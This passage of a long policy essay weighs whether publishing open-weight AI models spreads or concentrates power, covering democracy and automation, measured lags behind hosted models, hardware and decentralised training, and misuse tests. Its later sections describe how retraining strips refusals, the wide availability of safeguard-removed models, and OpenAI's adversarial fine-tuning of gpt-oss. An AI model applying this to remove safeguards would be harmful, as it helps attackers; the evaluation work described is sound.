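| Equality | Likely to fall, though the evidence is not conclusive | Lower profits for AI companies, but workers are still replaceable |
| Rulers' fear of revolt | Weaker, unless autonomous weapons spread widely | Helps both dissidents and police |
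| Mass armies | Governments need far fewer soldiers | Little |
| Educated workers | Unclear, but a small skilled group may be enough | Perhaps faster automation |
| Innovation | No good reason to expect democracies to do better | Dictatorships get the same models |
| Success in war | Loyal soldiers and better technology may matter less | Dictatorships catch up sooner |
| Use of information | The advantage most likely to disappear | Dictatorships can analyse more of their own data |

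He thinks the automation of labour and rising inequality are the greatest threats, and that automated armies and cheaper repression contribute. The last three rows count against publishing weights, because a democracy that leads in AI gives away part of its lead when its companies publish strong models. This matters less if Chinese companies publish equally good ones.

His review is probably too pessimistic, partly because it mostly excludes factors such as a history of political pluralism or having democratic neighbours, which are among those that automation would affect least. He considers these factors less central and harder to influence. He warns that small samples and confounding factors make it hard to generalise from his findings.

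The closest thing to a test is a country that became rich without needing much work from its citizens. Boix finds that rich dictatorships are mainly oil exporters, and von Knebel worries that data and computing power may turn out to be like oil. The comparison is imperfect. The owners of an oil field can't move it to escape a high tax, which gives them a strong reason to keep power away from voters, whereas an AI company can build its next data centre in another country. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and it has stayed one. That is encouraging for countries that are already democracies when advanced AI arrives, although Norway still needs most of its people to work.

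The right to vote is also easier to keep than to win. Pensioners can't strike and don't fight in wars, but politicians in rich democracies are very careful not to upset them, because they vote. Boix similarly argues that when a new technology harms many voters, elected politicians have a reason to retrain them, compensate them or slow the technology down. He therefore considers democratic breakdown unlikely in rich countries. He is more worried about emerging economies, which could lose factories to automated plants in richer countries and often have no elections to force a response.

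This reassurance holds only while votes decide what governments do. Boix himself notes that the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40 percent in 2012. He also expects companies that employ few people to resist paying for schools and health care, which earlier employers supported because they needed trained and healthy workers. Pensioners have always had working relatives who could strike on their behalf. Nobody knows how well votes would protect people if hardly anyone could strike.

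### Cheap weapons and expensive ones

Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945) offers a different theory, which seems to favour spreading AI. He proposed that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. Muskets made the American and French revolutions possible, and smuggled rifles let Boers and Moroccans fight for their independence. Tanks, battleships and bombers favour large industrial states. Orwell expected the atomic bomb to strengthen two or three superpowers and leave oppressed people with even less hope of revolt.

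Some of the record supports him. Much of democracy's growth before 1920 came in the age of the rifle, and in 1940 German tanks and aircraft helped destroy democracy in France, Belgium and the Netherlands within weeks. But after 1945 the most powerful weapons became far more expensive, and democracy spread further than ever before. Cheap assault rifles later reached nearly every poor country. In Somalia they helped arm rival militias, and no democracy followed. Von Knebel also reports that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had about 15 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO's air support to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi.

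Orwell admitted that his rule would have exceptions, and a defender could say that nuclear weapons don't count because no government can use them to control its own cities. But the rule becomes very hard to test if its defenders can decide afterwards which weapon was dominant.

Ancient Athens suggests that ordinary people's political power depends on how many people a ruler needs to use a weapon, rather than on how much the weapon costs. Athenian warships were expensive, but each needed about 170 rowers, many of them poor citizens, and Athens gave poor men an unusual amount of political power. The mass armies of the twentieth century also fit this rule, since they used expensive equipment but needed millions of soldiers.

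The two rules lead to different conclusions about AI. Copying a published model costs almost nothing, so by Orwell's rule, publishing weights should help ordinary people. But if the number of people needed matters instead, AI is bad for democracy whether it is cheap or expensive, because a few people can use it to do the work of many.

Orwell also saw the danger in a cheap weapon. He thought that if the bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have ended the centralised police state, or "plunged us back into barbarism". Bostrom described a similar possibility, which he called "easy nukes", more than seventy years later. Orwell's rule is about whether people can resist a government, but that ability is little use if they can't protect themselves from one another.

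### Whether owning a model would give people power

Automation weakens workers whether or not anyone publishes the models. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $50,000 a year and a hosted model can do the same work for $5,000. A published model that does it for $1,000 saves the employer more, but the clerk loses the job either way. Publication mainly shifts money from the AI company to employers and, if employers compete, to their customers. Publication may also speed up automation, because employers could save money by replacing workers who cost less than a hosted model.

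*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the effects of AI to the resource curse. Governments that live on oil or minerals tend to neglect their citizens, and if AI did most of the work, governments and companies would have the same reason to stop investing in people. The hopeful view is that people could make up for this by using AI themselves. Drago and Laine propose three remedies. The first is to protect society against AI catastrophes, so that fear of them doesn't become a reason to centralise power. The second is to spread AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and later to give everyone AI that is loyal to them. The third is to make institutions more democratic, although they doubt that institutions alone would hold if people had no economic value.

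The second remedy has some support. Boix thinks AI might make machinery so cheap that almost anyone could set up an automated workshop. Mobile phones have already cut costs for African farmers, and online platforms have let homeowners compete with hotels. But those farmers had land and the homeowners had rooms to let. The technology made their property more valuable and did much less for people without property.

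The same is likely to be true of AI models. If everyone has the same model, competition will push the price of its work down towards the cost of running it. The profits will then go to whoever owns what remains scarce, such as chips, electricity and land. If computing equipment earns 10 percent a year after expenses, a family with a free model and a $2,000 computer would make $200 a year, while a company with the same model and $1 billion of equipment would make $100 million. The family would still benefit from having a free tutor and lawyer, but unlike workers, who can strike, it could not withhold anything that the company or the government needed.

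In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a much bleaker future as a worst case. He accepts that if cheap, open AI let small organisations run human-level systems on their own computers, the leading companies could no longer coerce people or countries by threatening to cut them off. He thought this had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong, cheap model in January 2025. Even then, profits might go to a few large companies that build services on top of the models. When the internet spread, companies such as Google and Amazon profited most, rather than the firms that supplied the equipment.

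Carvalho's greater fear is that an elite with capable robots would need nobody else, and so would have no material reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income. This fear does not depend on how concentrated the AI industry is. Even brutal medieval lords needed peasants to grow their food. He imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and clean its house. Because the family buys and sells nothing, the government has no transactions to tax.

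That last step is not very convincing, because the family would still have to buy advanced chips, which no household could make, and would need land, which a government can easily find and tax. The more important question is whether the government would still want to tax the family on everyone else's behalf. Carvalho's best evidence on this is about repression. He cites research by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, who found that local governments in China bought facial recognition systems after unrest and that the systems reduced it. If strikes have already stopped working and protest does too, elections are the main way left to make a government act for people it does not need.

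Open models would make it harder to cut people off from AI, but they would not give people a share of the income it generates. To do that, Boix suggests giving each person some capital at birth and letting them spend only the returns. A tax on robots might fund this. Voters would have a much better chance of winning such a scheme while employers and armies still need them. Drago and Laine fear that today's power structures could otherwise become permanent.

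## Measurements of how widely AI is spread

People who want to use AI themselves to make up for lost bargaining power, or to attack someone, need models nearly as good as the ones companies and governments use, and machines that can run them. Anyone with an internet connection can download the best open-weight models, which are a few months behind the best hosted ones. Running the largest of them takes equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, though smaller ones run on a gaming computer. Making a strong model from scratch still takes a company with a lot of chips.

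### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Epoch AI estimates the capability lag between open-weight and hosted models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The first GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each day in the study period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which no hosted model was significantly better. The lag for that day is the time elapsed since that date, and Epoch AI averages the lags over all the days.

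Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. On these scores, K2.6 was five months behind at release.

The scores are uncertain. The range for K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, so it may have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model. Epoch AI therefore recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. By this generous rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It would be six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

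The gap in points suggests that six months is closer to the truth for early 2026. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, with a likely range of 7 to 11. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Others have measured the lag differently. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day each model's weights became public to the first hosted model that scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, compared their hacking skills. Epoch AI made a similar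 comparison, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*. When Moonshot's largest model came out in July 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave an overall judgement of it in *On Kimi K3*.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average for January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
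| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, overall | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking | Before Kimi K3 | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3 | Day of release, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Day of release, November 2026 | 64 days |

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model appears, then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. If nobody had published anything better than K3 in the hundred days before K3.1 Pro, the lag would have risen from 95 days to 195 and averaged 145. A figure taken on release days will therefore be lower than a daily average, even if both use the same scores.

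The choice of tests makes at least as much difference. Raschka puts K3 95 days behind, but its unofficial score on Epoch AI's index fell between those of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which Mowshowitz counts as six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Results on single tests vary even more. According to Moonshot's own model card, K3 beat Claude Fable 5, one of the leading hosted models at the time, at finding information on the web (91.2 against 88.0), but scored lower on a set of very hard exam questions (43.5 against 53.3).

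Open-weight models also look better on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models* finds, across 17 tests, that they lag by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can train for a test they can see, and Epoch AI accepts that this probably makes its own estimate of the lag too low. Moonshot also ran all its tests of K3 at the highest effort setting, where Mowshowitz says it uses much more text than Fable would on similar tests. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight ones struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

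Longer tasks seem to widen the gap too. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK institute's finding that open-weight models were further behind on long hacking exercises than on narrow ones. In one long exercise, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag for open-weight models, about seven months, on a spatial reasoning test about assembling IKEA furniture.

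All these estimates mainly compare open-weight models with hosted models that the public can use, but companies often have better models that they have not released. Mowshowitz thought K3 was still solidly behind Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced more than three months earlier. A government or company with early access to such models is therefore further ahead of the public than the table shows. This gap matters more to anyone who wants open models as a check on power, and nobody outside the companies can measure it well.

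### Whether the lag is shrinking

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended a line through two years of results on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that open models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero on that date. Dborin, who co-founded the AI company Doubleword, did not take this projection very seriously. He repeated the exercise for 18 separate tests and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the lag at 93 days, using a different Artificial Analysis index.

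The other evidence on the trend is mixed. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose slightly, from three months to four. The UK institute's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7, but Epoch AI's later figure of 6–7 months is at the top of that range. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for hosted models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up within a year, but Dborin's line is a good reason not to count on that.

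Comparisons across several years are especially unreliable. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, points out that an index built from today's hard tests gives every model from 2023 a very low score, so their order is mostly noise. To address this, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history into eras and uses the tests that defined the frontier in each. We can say with confidence only that open models have usually lagged the frontier by two to seven months, or longer on private tests, and that the gap has not disappeared.

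A month of lag is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Hosted models can finish about half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours. If that task length doubles every 5.5 months, open-weight models that lag by 4.4 months can finish half of the tasks that take about seven hours. If it doubled twice as fast, the same lag would put them at about four hours. Mowshowitz makes this point about K3. He thinks Chinese models are now fewer months behind the frontier but that "the months are denser now".

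For a government, the lag matters mainly as the warning time that Lambert wants to preserve. The daily average overstates this time, which ends the day someone releases an equally capable model. Release-day figures are therefore safer to plan around, and the latest, for K3.1 Pro, is only 64 days. But that figure measures general ability, and the warning time for a particular danger depends on the lag on tests for that danger. For hacking, it has recently been several months.

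For users whose requests the hosted models refuse, there is no lag at all. On Moonshot's own coding test, which includes security tasks, Fable 5 passed 13 of 80 tasks to a weaker model and refused another. (This also lowers the hosted models' scores, so some of the progress that open-weight models seem to have made comes from their rivals' safeguards.)

### Who can run a large open-weight model

Very large models such as Kimi K3 need a lot of equipment to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each piece of text, according to Moonshot's model card. Most of its layers each contain 896 smaller networks, called experts, and the model selects 16 of them at a time. This saves a lot of computing but no memory, because all the experts must be kept in memory in case the next piece of text needs different ones.

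Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights in 4 bits each, or half a byte, so together the weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) and the chip maker AMD (2026). On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, it would take about a day and a half.

The model then has to fit into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. A common type, NVIDIA's H100, has 80 gigabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack (2026) measured the K3 files at 1,561 gigabytes, so just holding the model takes 20 H100s. Using it takes more, because the chips also need room for the text they are working on. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s, which it rents out for $64 an hour in total. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used free program for running models, recommends eight newer chips with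 much more memory each. Shortly before the release, Northflank, another cloud company, reported that Moonshot recommended 64 or more chips, presumably for serving many customers at once.

The model can fit on fewer than twenty H100s if people compress the weights further. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, on Hugging Face, is a version that someone outside Moonshot compressed to about 2.5 bits per weight. If every weight took 2.5 bits, the model would be 875 gigabytes and fit on 11 H100s. Compression this heavy usually makes a model somewhat worse.

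AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so buying 20 would cost several hundred thousand dollars. At Hyperstack's price, renting 32 chips would cost about $3,000 for a weekend or $560,000 for a year. A university, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford that. Most individuals could afford to rent them only briefly, from a company that knows who they are.

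For most people it makes more sense to use K3 through somebody else's servers. Willison reports that seven companies were offering it within a day of its release, mostly for $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. (A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word.) Ignoring the cost of input, someone paying $64 an hour for their own chips would have to generate more than about 4.3 million tokens an hour, or roughly three million words, to spend less than they would with a provider. So those who run K3 themselves will mostly have an enormous amount of work for it or a strong reason for privacy, as a hospital with confidential records or a fraudster would.

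Most use of the largest open-weight models therefore probably passes through companies that a government can regulate, much as Goldsmith and Wu found for the internet. Moonshot also has some control over these companies through K3's licence. A business that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million a year. These controls don't affect a person who has the model's files and enough chips to run it, and who ignores the licence.

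### What runs on one consumer card

A much smaller model can run privately on a single graphics card made for gaming. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the lag may be longer in practice because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough update. In February 2026, Alibaba released a model with 35 billion weights, which take up about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits. Alibaba's hosted version scores 144.9, almost the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6), which came out at the end of March 2025. That suggests a lag of about 11 months. The estimate is very uncertain, because the Alibaba model's score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151, a range that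 covers more than eight months of progress at the frontier. The compressed version that fits on the card might also be slightly worse than the hosted one.

So the need for expensive hardware makes private users wait longer for an ability, but it doesn't keep it from them permanently. If the pattern continues, a gaming computer will be able to do by around the end of 2027 what the best hosted models could do in December 2026. The family with a $2,000 computer from the previous section will then usually be working with AI about a year behind its employer's.

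### How training over the internet works

Ordinary training needs constant communication because each group of chips holds its own copy of the model, and the groups have to average their adjustments after every batch of text to keep the copies identical. For a model with 671 billion weights, that means sending and receiving 671 billion numbers each time.

Inside a data centre, this exchange takes seconds or less. Epoch AI assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At that speed, one exchange would take about eight days if each number is 32 bits long. Repeating it for every update in DeepSeek-V3's training gives Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years.

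DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for many updates, called inner steps.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the start, and sends only that total change.
4. The network averages the changes and applies them to the shared model. This is the outer step. Every site then takes the new copy and begins again.

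Epoch AI reports that letting each site take up to 500 training steps between exchanges caused only a small loss of quality. Exchanging 500 times less often would cut communication time from 5,000 years to about ten. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut it by a further factor of eight, to about 16 months. Engineers can reduce it further by sending only the largest changes and saving the small ones for later, or by exchanging one part of the model while the sites keep training.

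Training across separate sites is less efficient because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. By a simple extrapolation, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to train an equally good model.

DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for large models. The alternative is to give each computer a slice of the model, as the Agora network did, and pass partial results from one slice to the next. This suits large models because doubling a model's width doubles the data the computers exchange but quadruples the calculation they do, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time.

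The last stage of training is easier to spread out. Developers now improve models by having them attempt many problems and reinforcing the attempts that work. Separate computers can generate these attempts with very little contact. In a run called INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines did this for a model with 32 billion weights. The volunteers started from a model that Alibaba had published. For a loose network that wants a strong model in the next few years, this is probably more realistic than training one from scratch, but it depends on a company publishing the weights first.

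### Whether decentralised training could catch up

Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at the frontier's scale, and its doubts are about whether enough computers can be gathered. If decentralised runs grow 20-fold a year and frontier runs grow fivefold, the thousandfold gap between them shrinks by a factor of four each year and closes in about five years, slightly less than Epoch AI's own figure. If decentralised runs grew tenfold a year instead, closing the gap would take about ten years.

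At 20 times a year, the computing used in decentralised training runs would grow 3.2 million times in five years. Epoch AI looked for precedents on a similar scale. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates proteins. At its peak it had more computing power than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, and 100 days at that level would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would pay for a data centre able to train a frontier model at the end of 2025. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs could use between 50 and 5,000 times as much computing as they did then. It thinks the current growth could last three to six years. That seems generous, because at 20 times a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take just under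 three years.

Epoch AI's comparison with Bitcoin also leaves out a difference in motive. Bitcoin miners bought $30 billion of equipment because the network pays them in coins they can sell. A network that gives away its model needs another source of money. The companies that could afford a frontier training run have little reason to do it over the internet, because their own data centres are more efficient.

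The runs reported in 2026 fall short of the trend. The largest earlier runs used up to 6 × 10²³ operations, so growth of 20 times a year would produce a run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of that, and Agora's model was much smaller. Two runs are too few to show that growth has stalled, but neither suggests that a frontier run is close.

The finished models are also far behind. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1, a decentralised model with 10 billion weights, at about 98 on its index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November 2026 was 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2.

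Decentralised training may matter more than these numbers suggest, because a model can be nearly as good as the frontier without using as much computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 1 percent of the computing xAI used for Grok 4, released six months earlier, yet K2.5 scores slightly higher. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Moonshot may have had help from other companies' models; Mowshowitz says K3 clearly learned partly from Claude's answers. But better methods and chips will make a given ability cheaper to train for everyone, including volunteers, so Epoch AI expects decentralised models not to trail very far behind. Dispersed training could therefore weaken rules that depend on computing thresholds.

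### Where the computing power is

Computing power is much more concentrated than the models. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The United Nations panel found similar shares for the largest clusters. American export rules partly explain China's small share. The amount of computing power added worldwide each quarter has been growing by a factor of about two and a half a year.

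Within countries, a few companies buy much of the computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, its annual spending would exceed the value of all the equipment in the Bitcoin network. The largest active network for decentralised training that Epoch AI could find at the end of 2025 had about a three-hundredth of the power of a single frontier data centre.

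No single data centre has much of the world's AI computing power, however. In late 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, one of the largest data centres, had the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2 percent. A government could probably track every frontier training run by watching a manageable number of sites. Tracking everyone who has the 20 or 30 chips that K3 needs would be much harder. The world total is enough for about half a million groups of 32 chips. Most of the chips belong to cloud companies and large developers, so far fewer parties control such a group, but there are many places to rent one.

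The United States also has little control over which models people can download, even though it has most of the chips. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo, at 177 days. American companies' releases did not shorten the open-weight lag on that date, but without Chinese companies' releases it would have been about six months instead of three.

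## Tests and incidents of misuse of published models

A model three months behind the frontier may still be good enough to help somebody break into a hospital's computers or plan a biological attack. Researchers have tested how much AI models can help people who try hard to misuse them, and security agencies have begun to report what attackers do. Attacks on computers are becoming more common, but most exploit weaknesses that organisations already know how to fix. The evidence on biological weapons comes almost entirely from experiments and is much less settled.

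### How long safeguards last

Retraining can undo a published model's refusals because fine-tuning rarely removes what the model already knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that likens fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around the model's intact abilities. Retraining broke earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, and often much sooner. Some safeguards also fail by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained two specially protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection soon stopped working.

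Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to remove them themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The number of these models is a poor measure of harm, because many users probably have harmless reasons for wanting them. Refusals also annoy novelists and security researchers. But because these models are so easy to get, a government judging what a determined attacker could do with a published model should give almost no weight to its refusals and much more to its knowledge and skills.

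### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of training it to refuse requests. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program flagged every document that contained at least two suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, between 8 and 9 percent of the total. A milder filter used a small AI classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

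The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that overlap with weapons research. On the standard set of questions, always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25 percent. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the possible answers. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, though they did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology.

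The filtered models also learned little of the missing material when the researchers tried to teach it to them. The filtering withstood 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much training in absolute terms, since each attempt took two chips about 17 hours. They think good text would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The documents and questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to put together, enough to deter a lone attacker but not a government, and truly dangerous material might cost more.

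Filtering has a serious weakness. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A second type of safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, helped with this, but no safeguard they tried withstood retraining and supplied text together. If the text is easy to find online, an attacker could read it without a model, so the model adds less. The tested models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and a model that size might work out some of the missing facts from the other biology it learned.

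Removing only some of the biology data from training seems to reduce a model's ability in biology very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full data, and found no clear difference in biology.

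Moonshot tried something similar for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training, so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
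|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably for two reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with a lot of further training, so it presumably kept K3's hacking skills. Hacking is also harder to separate from ordinary programming than weapons research is from ordinary biology, because finding a bug takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it.

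Even so, Moonshot arguably met its own aim, because its published model scored below DeepSeek's. But the cuts probably made little difference to attackers, who could download DeepSeek's higher-scoring model instead. Moonshot's model scored 81 percent as published, and somebody who retrained it on the missing material might recover some of the lost performance.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

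Before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model but could not build one like it from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. Then they trained one version to do biology using a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles.

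The altered biology model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own tests. It was slightly better overall than the other open-weight models of the time. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the "High" risk level in biology or hacking. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

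This is a much better test than counting how often a model refuses, and more developers should run it. If anything, the comparison exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models similarly. But OpenAI was judging its own product. Özcan and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

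gpt-oss was fairly safe to publish because it was not capable enough to be very dangerous. That reassurance is also out of date, because open-weight models have improved a great deal since. By April 2026, the best of them scored higher on Epoch AI's general index than GPT-5, which OpenAI released after o3.

Comparing each new model with those already available can also hide how much attackers gain over many releases. If each of ten releases made attackers 5 percent more effective, every increase would look marginal, but the combined increase would be 63 percent. The baseline has already shifted considerably. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared how much the company's new model and Kimi K3 helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work.

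### Whether AI helps novices with biology

Planning an experiment is much easier than carrying it out, so the most informative trial tested people in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the usual safety filters switched off. Nobody told either group which procedures to follow or which materials to use.

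Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three main tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In growing cells, one of the three main tasks, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That is far below the thousandfold increase in the number of dangerous people that would overwhelm the police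 in the worked example on expected harm.

The participants' experience helps explain why the effect was small. The models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because many participants needed to see how to do manual tasks. People who had the models thought them less useful by the end than in the second week, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

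AI makes a much bigger difference to work that novices can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on questions and coding tasks relevant to biosecurity from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or by a factor of about 3.5. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio.) On a virology problem-solving test, their average score rose from 5 to 28 percent. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes a trial with 527 teams, whose work experts graded without knowing who had used AI. Overall, the help from AI fell below the paper's threshold for concern, though it was slightly above the threshold for radiological weapons. Biological weapons were the least worrying.

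*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Novices may therefore be the wrong people to study. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience gave this advantage, but they could check only for the cell-growing task, and hardly any of their participants had much experience. A trial with a few hundred biology graduates would be a better test of this.

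Hong and colleagues used hosted models in their trial, but a hosted model without its filters is much like a downloaded model of the same ability. Open-weight models had reached the level of mid-2025 hosted models by early 2026, so the trial gives a rough idea of what a novice could have done with a downloaded model in early 2026. It is a much weaker guide to the models people can download now.

### Cyberattacks in late 2026

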